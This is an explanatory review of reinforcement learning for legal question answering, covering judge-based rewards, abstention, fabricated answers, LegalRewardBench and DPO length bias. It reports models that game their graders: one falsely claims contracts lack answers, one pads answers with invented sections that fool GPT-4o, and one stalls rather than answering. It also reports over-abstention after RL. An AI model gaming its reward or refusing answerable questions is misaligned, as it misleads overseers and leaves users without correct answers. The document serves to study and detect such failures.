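| Check | Scale AI's contract model | The yes-or-no model |
|---|---|---|
| Report false abstentions and unusable responses | Many claims of silence on questions with a reference answer | No usable answer to 89% of answerable questions |
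| Grade with a judge not used in training | A score far below 90% at step 300, if the judge resists the trick | Low accuracy despite a rising reward |
| Have people read a sample | Claims that contradict the lawyers' answers | Long responses with no yes or no |
| Include matched answerable questions | The same claim with or without the clause | The same stalling with or without the evidence |

The false-abstention rate should come from the lawyers' labels. If a question is labeled "answerable", any response stating that the contract doesn't contain the answer is wrong, and a program can count these errors without relying on the judge to decide whether the question has an answer. Unusable responses need a separate count, because the yes-or-no model rarely answered, but its responses may never have stated that information was missing.

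These counts also matter when a model has not learned to exploit errors in its judge. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general-knowledge questions before and after RL that rewarded correct answers and penalised wrong ones. Wrong answers fell from 44.5% to about 5%, but right answers also fell, from 23.0% to 11.9%, and the model abstained on the other 83.0%.

Testing a model with a different judge from the one used in training matters even when the test questions are new. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a Qwen3-4B model trained with GPT-4o as its judge. On 150 questions from a benchmark left out of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the model's answers as correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. The model had learned to use headings, bullet points and invented background sections that GPT-4o tended to favour. A simple search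 for the reference answer revealed the problem, but repeating the test with GPT-4o would not have, because it gave almost the same score each time when it graded the same answers five times.

A second judge may share the first one's weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the errors of nine leading judges overlap so much that the judges together are worth about two independent votes. A second judge can also apply the same flawed criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a later Scale AI study of medical and science questions, found that strong judges with a list of criteria preferred the trained model, while those without it preferred the original. For legal questions, at least one measure should check the answer against the contract or a lawyer's reference, because a new judge that also rewarded legal style would have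 scored the stalling model highly.

Reading a small sample of responses would have been enough to find the trick. If 12% of the contract model's answers at step 100 relied on it, a random sample of 20 would have had a 92% chance of including at least one. At step 300, five answers would almost certainly have been enough. Readers need the contract or the reference answer, since "the contract lists no exhibits" looks reasonable without them. They also need to read new samples during training. In the smaller test of the yes-or-no model, accuracy had fallen from 50.0% at step 15 to 33.3% at step 45, less than a tenth of the way through the run.

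Matched questions show whether a model's abstentions depend on the evidence. Franzone and colleagues ask the same legal question twice, once with the supporting passage among ten passages and once with that passage and its close neighbours removed. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* similarly replaces the correct option in multiple-choice questions with a wrong one. A tester could ask about a contract's liability cap using the original agreement and a copy with the clause and every reference to it removed. A model that has learned to detect missing clauses would abstain much more often on the copy, whereas one that has learned only to avoid answering would abstain about equally often on both.

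## Reward models that prefer refusal when the evidence is missing

Scale AI's contract model could earn reward for false abstentions partly because its judge wasn't given the contract. A judge that has the same text as the model can check whether an abstention is justified. Franzone and colleagues tried to train such a judge for legal questions. Their reward model scores a response using the question and the retrieved passages. A refusal (their word for an abstention) should score higher than an invented answer when the passages lack the answer, and lower than an answer when they contain it.

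### How LegalRewardBench pairs good and bad responses

The LegalRewardBench dataset builds on Legal RAG Bench, a set of 100 questions that experts wrote about the Criminal Charge Book of the Australian state of Victoria. Each question comes with a reference answer and the one passage, out of 4,876, that supports it. The questions share few words with their supporting passages, so a keyword search often misses the right passage.

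The researchers turned these questions into pairs of responses in four steps:

1. A program assembles six sets of ten passages for each question. Three sets contain the supporting passage. The other three leave out that passage and its topic family, which is every passage from the same part of the book. For a passage in section 5.7.3, the program removes all of 5.7. It fills the remaining places at random, by keyword search or by a search for similar meaning.
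2. Four open models, with 14 to 744 billion parameters, answer each question from each set, which gives 2,400 responses.
3. An LLM judge, GPT-OSS-120B, labels each response as an answer or a refusal. It also checks whether each answer has support in the passages, reaches the right conclusion and is complete.
4. A program compares the four responses to the same question and passages, two at a time, and keeps the pairs in which one response is better. Of 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 produced a usable pair.

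The program ranks a refusal above any answer when the supporting passage is missing, and below any answer when the passage is present. It ranks two answers by how well they are supported, then by correctness, then by completeness.

One question is whether a judge must excuse a juror who knows the accused. According to the supporting passage, a court may excuse jurors who can't be impartial. One model answered no, because the passage doesn't require the judge to excuse the juror, and another refused to answer, saying the context was insufficient. The program prefers the first response. If the passage and its topic family were missing, it would prefer the refusal, even though "no" would still be legally correct.

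Half of the pairs (610) have an answer ranked above a refusal, 347 have a refusal ranked above an answer, and the other 263 compare two answers. Some of the preferred answers in the first group are poor, because the rules rank even a wrong answer above an unnecessary refusal. When the supporting passage was present, about a fifth of the models' answers were unsupported, wrong or incomplete. A law firm that worries more about wrong citations than about extra reviews would want a different ranking.

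The responses also show how often the four models made each error before anyone trained a reward model.

| How the program chose the other passages | Answered without the supporting passage | Gave no answer despite having it |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.0% | 21.5% |
| Keyword search | 26.0% | 25.0% |
| Search by meaning | 26.2% | 25.0% |

The models fabricated about five times as often when the passages were on a related subject as when they were random. The higher rates are more realistic, because a failed search in a legal product returns related passages. However, some of the answers counted as fabrications may have been supported, because the same legal rule can appear in two parts of a book, and the preference rules count every answer as a fabrication once the original passage and its topic family are removed.

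Three other LLM judges labelled the same responses. The four judges agreed 99.9% of the time on whether a response was an answer or a refusal, and using the other judges' labels would have reversed 1.2% of the pairs. No lawyers checked the labels.

### How DPO trains the scorer

Franzone and colleagues trained ordinary language models as reward models. A language model can score any text by estimating the probability of each token given the question, the passages and the preceding tokens. The usual score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and lower values mean less likely text.

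DPO changes these probabilities using the preferred and rejected response in each pair. It starts with two identical copies of the model, trains one and keeps the other frozen as a reference:

- *D* = log-probability of a response under the trained copy − its log-probability under the frozen copy
- Loss = −log σ(β × (*D* of the preferred response − *D* of the rejected response))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly a given difference counts. At the start, the copies are identical, so both *D*s are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of a refusal by 5 and lowers that of an invented answer by 5, the loss falls to 0.31 with β = 0.1, the value the researchers used.

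Supervised fine-tuning on the same data uses only the preferred response. It can make a good refusal more likely without making the invented answer less likely, so the invented answer may still be the more likely of the two.

### Why short refusals can win for the wrong reason

A sum of log-probabilities depends on length. Every extra token adds another negative number, so a long response tends to have a lower total. *REFA* (2024) gives a short proof for two responses whose tokens are equally probable on average. The effect can even outweigh a real difference in probability, as in this made-up example:

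| | Refusal | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 12 | 104 |
| Average log-probability per token | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Total | **−12** | −52 |

The model assigns the invented answer a higher probability per token (typically 61%, against 37% for the refusal), but the refusal has the higher total score because it is shorter. The lengths are realistic, since refusals average 12 tokens and answers 104 in LegalRewardBench's pairs with missing evidence. When the passages contain the answer, refusals average 11 tokens and answers 94, so the same scorer would probably prefer the refusal there too. A program that always chose the shorter response would get almost all of the 347 missing-evidence pairs right and almost all of the 610 pairs where the passages contain the answer wrong.

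One remedy is to divide the total by the number of tokens, as *SimPO* (2024) does. In the example, the averages are −1.0 and −0.5, so the invented answer now scores higher than the refusal. This ranking is wrong, but it shows that the model has not yet learned to prefer the refusal, which the total had hidden. Franzone and colleagues used the average for their legal pairs and the total for a general benchmark.

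During DPO training, length has the opposite effect. The quantity *D* measures a change in probability, and small changes add up over a long response. If training raises every token's log-probability by 0.05, the refusal gains 0.6 and the long answer 5.2. According to *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025), this often leads DPO to favour needlessly long responses. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, avoids the problem by averaging *D* over the tokens.

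Franzone and colleagues instead changed the data. They had Ministral-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, replace the short responses with longer ones. When the evidence was missing, the model wrote a two- or three-sentence refusal explaining what the passages lacked, and when it was present, the model replaced the rejected refusal with an invented answer.

### What the training improved

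Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher score. Random guessing would score 50%. The table shows the results for Ministral-8B on 280 length-balanced legal pairs, 124 from the validation set and 156 from the test set. The general pairs come from ContextualJudgeBench, a benchmark without a legal focus.

| Training pairs | Pairwise accuracy |
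|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| Original legal pairs | 61.9% |
| General and original legal pairs | 66.0% |
| General pairs | 67.6% |
| Length-balanced legal pairs | 81.8% |
| General and length-balanced legal pairs | 84.9% |

The original legal pairs hardly helped, and adding them to the general pairs was no better than using the general pairs alone. Rewriting the short responses helped much more. Part of that gain may come from familiarity with the rewritten text, because only the models in the last two rows were trained on text rewritten in the same way as the test.

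On the 156 test pairs, DPO raised accuracy from 56.4% to 91.7%, while supervised fine-tuning on the same data reached 58.3%. Only 47 of the pairs concern missing evidence.

Franzone and colleagues give separate refusal scores as numbers only for ContextualJudgeBench.

| Ministral-8B on general questions | Before training | After training on both kinds of pair |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers a refusal when the evidence is missing | 30.0% | 78.0% |
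| Prefers an answer when the evidence is present | 74.4% | 93.0% |

This is the study's best evidence that the model learned to check the passages. If it had simply learned to prefer refusals, the second rate would have fallen. But the percentages are consistent with samples of 50 and 43 pairs, which would give the 78% a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 87%. The scores also use summed log-probabilities, so response length may have affected them.

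Skywork-Reward-8B, a ready-made reward model for general chat responses, did far worse. It scored the refusal higher in only 2% of the pairs with missing evidence. Using those scores as the reward in RL would probably teach a model to fabricate answers.

### A shortcut in the length-balanced pairs

Rewriting the test pairs introduced a new problem, because almost every remaining refusal is now the preferred response. In the original pairs, a refusal was the better response in 47 cases and the worse one in 91, so a scorer had to read the passages to tell which. Now a scorer that always favours refusals would get those 47 pairs right without reading the passages.

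Each of the other 91 pairs now contains an answer from one of the four original models and one that Ministral-8B wrote after being told to ignore the passages. A scorer might tell the two apart by style, so in principle it could solve 138 of the 156 pairs without judging whether the passages answer the question. Franzone and colleagues could test this by scoring the pairs again without the passages. If accuracy stayed near 92%, the scorer would be relying on the wording of the responses.

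The validation pairs may be a better guide to how the reward model handles responses that models produce naturally. The published figures together imply an accuracy of about 77% on those 124 pairs, compared with 91.7% on the test pairs. The study's list of computing costs includes rewriting the training and test pairs but not the validation pairs, so these may have kept their original short refusals. If so, the reward model does clearly better than one that always favours refusals, but the headline figures overstate its accuracy on natural responses.

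### US housing law

Franzone and colleagues also tested whether the training helped outside Victorian criminal law. On 500 yes-or-no questions about US housing law, Ministral-8B's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4%. Every question came with the statute that answers it, and the two candidate responses were the right and wrong conclusions, so the test did not include refusals or missing evidence.

Much of the gain came from correcting a bias. Before training, the model gave "yes" the higher score almost every time, so it got 100% of the "yes" questions right and 0.3% of the "no" questions. After training, it got 60.7% and 74.2% right, respectively. The average of the two rates is a fairer measure because it doesn't depend on how many of the correct answers are "yes", and it rose from 50.2% to 67.4%.

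Two Qwen3.5 models gained less than three points on the same questions. On 117 US bar exam questions, Ministral-8B improved by about five questions, which could easily be chance.

### From better scores to fewer fabrications

None of these figures is a fabrication rate. Franzone and colleagues acknowledge that they never trained an answering model on their reward model's scores and didn't test whether the refined models themselves write better answers.

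A reward model that ranks answers well may still work poorly in training, because the answering model could learn to exploit the scores, as Scale AI's model did with its judge. At 78% accuracy, the invented answer also scores higher in about one case in five, and RL would reinforce fabrication on those questions.

The trained Ministral-8B is still a language model, so a direct test would be easy to run. The researchers could give it the held-out questions with and without the supporting passage, and count fabrications and false abstentions before and after DPO. The effect could be modest, since Muhamed and colleagues found refusal accuracy only slightly higher with DPO than with supervised fine-tuning.

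### Preference training against invented statutes

Two other studies trained models that write legal answers, but neither measured abstention. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* (Hu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used preference training to reduce invented statutes. Its benchmark, LegalHalBench, has 1,988 questions on Chinese civil and criminal law, which the model answers without retrieved passages.

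Training began with fine-tuning on about 16,000 answers by GPT-4-turbo, which was given real statutes and used them either to correct its citations or to write the answers. Three rounds of a modified version of DPO followed. In each round, the model answered the training questions, and a program removed the questions that the model now answered well. On the remaining questions, the model was trained to prefer the reference answer to its own.

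| GLM4 9B | Cited statutes without an error |
|---|---|
| Before training | 6.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 26.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning and ordinary DPO | 28.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning and modified DPO | 38.4% |

A citation counts as correct only if the statute's name, number and wording all match a real one, so the 61.6% counted as incorrect after training includes misquoted statutes as well as invented ones. Lawyers agreed with the automatic check on 98% of a sample of 100. The trained model did much better than GPT-4o, which scored 16.0%, though most of the gain over the original model came from supervised fine-tuning.

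The benchmark deliberately has no unanswerable questions. Hu and colleagues rephrased unclear civil questions "to ensure they are answerable" and report no abstention rate. The preferred answer in training was always substantive, so the model had no examples of abstaining when it couldn't recall the right statute.

### Citation rewards in Thai law

Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs for Thai Legal Question Answering with Efficient Semantic-Similarity Rewards*, used GRPO to improve citations. Their models receive a question and up to ten sections of Thai law, then write an answer and list the sections that support it. In one version, the reward has four parts:

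- 1 point for the required format
- 0.5 points for citing sections that are among those supplied
- up to 1 point for citing the right sections, measured by F1
- up to 1 point for similarity to the reference answer

If the response cites a section that the model did not receive, the whole reward drops to zero. This is a strong penalty for one kind of fabrication, and a program can apply it without an LLM judge.

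On questions similar to those in training, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's citation F1 from 0.41 to 0.71, compared with 0.57 for supervised fine-tuning. On harder questions from Thai tax rulings, its score fell from 0.21 to 0.16. Two related models with extra training on Thai text improved on both sets.

When Akarajaradwong and colleagues trained one of the Thai models without a reward for the answer itself, its citation F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.67, but its answers covered slightly less of the reference answer than before.

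Every training prompt included the right sections, so the training data had no questions on which the model should have abstained. The zero reward also doesn't stop a model from citing a supplied section that fails to support its answer. Such a response still earns the points for format and for citing a supplied section, while an abstention that cites nothing earns only the format point and any points for similarity.

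The tax test did contain questions with missing evidence, though the researchers hadn't designed it to. The search missed so many relevant sections that even a model citing every relevant section it received could reach an F1 of only 0.48. But the study scored answers against the reference answer even when the search hadn't found the law behind it, so a justified abstention would have counted as covering none of it. Separate scores for the questions for which the search found no relevant sections would have shown how often the trained models fabricated an answer.
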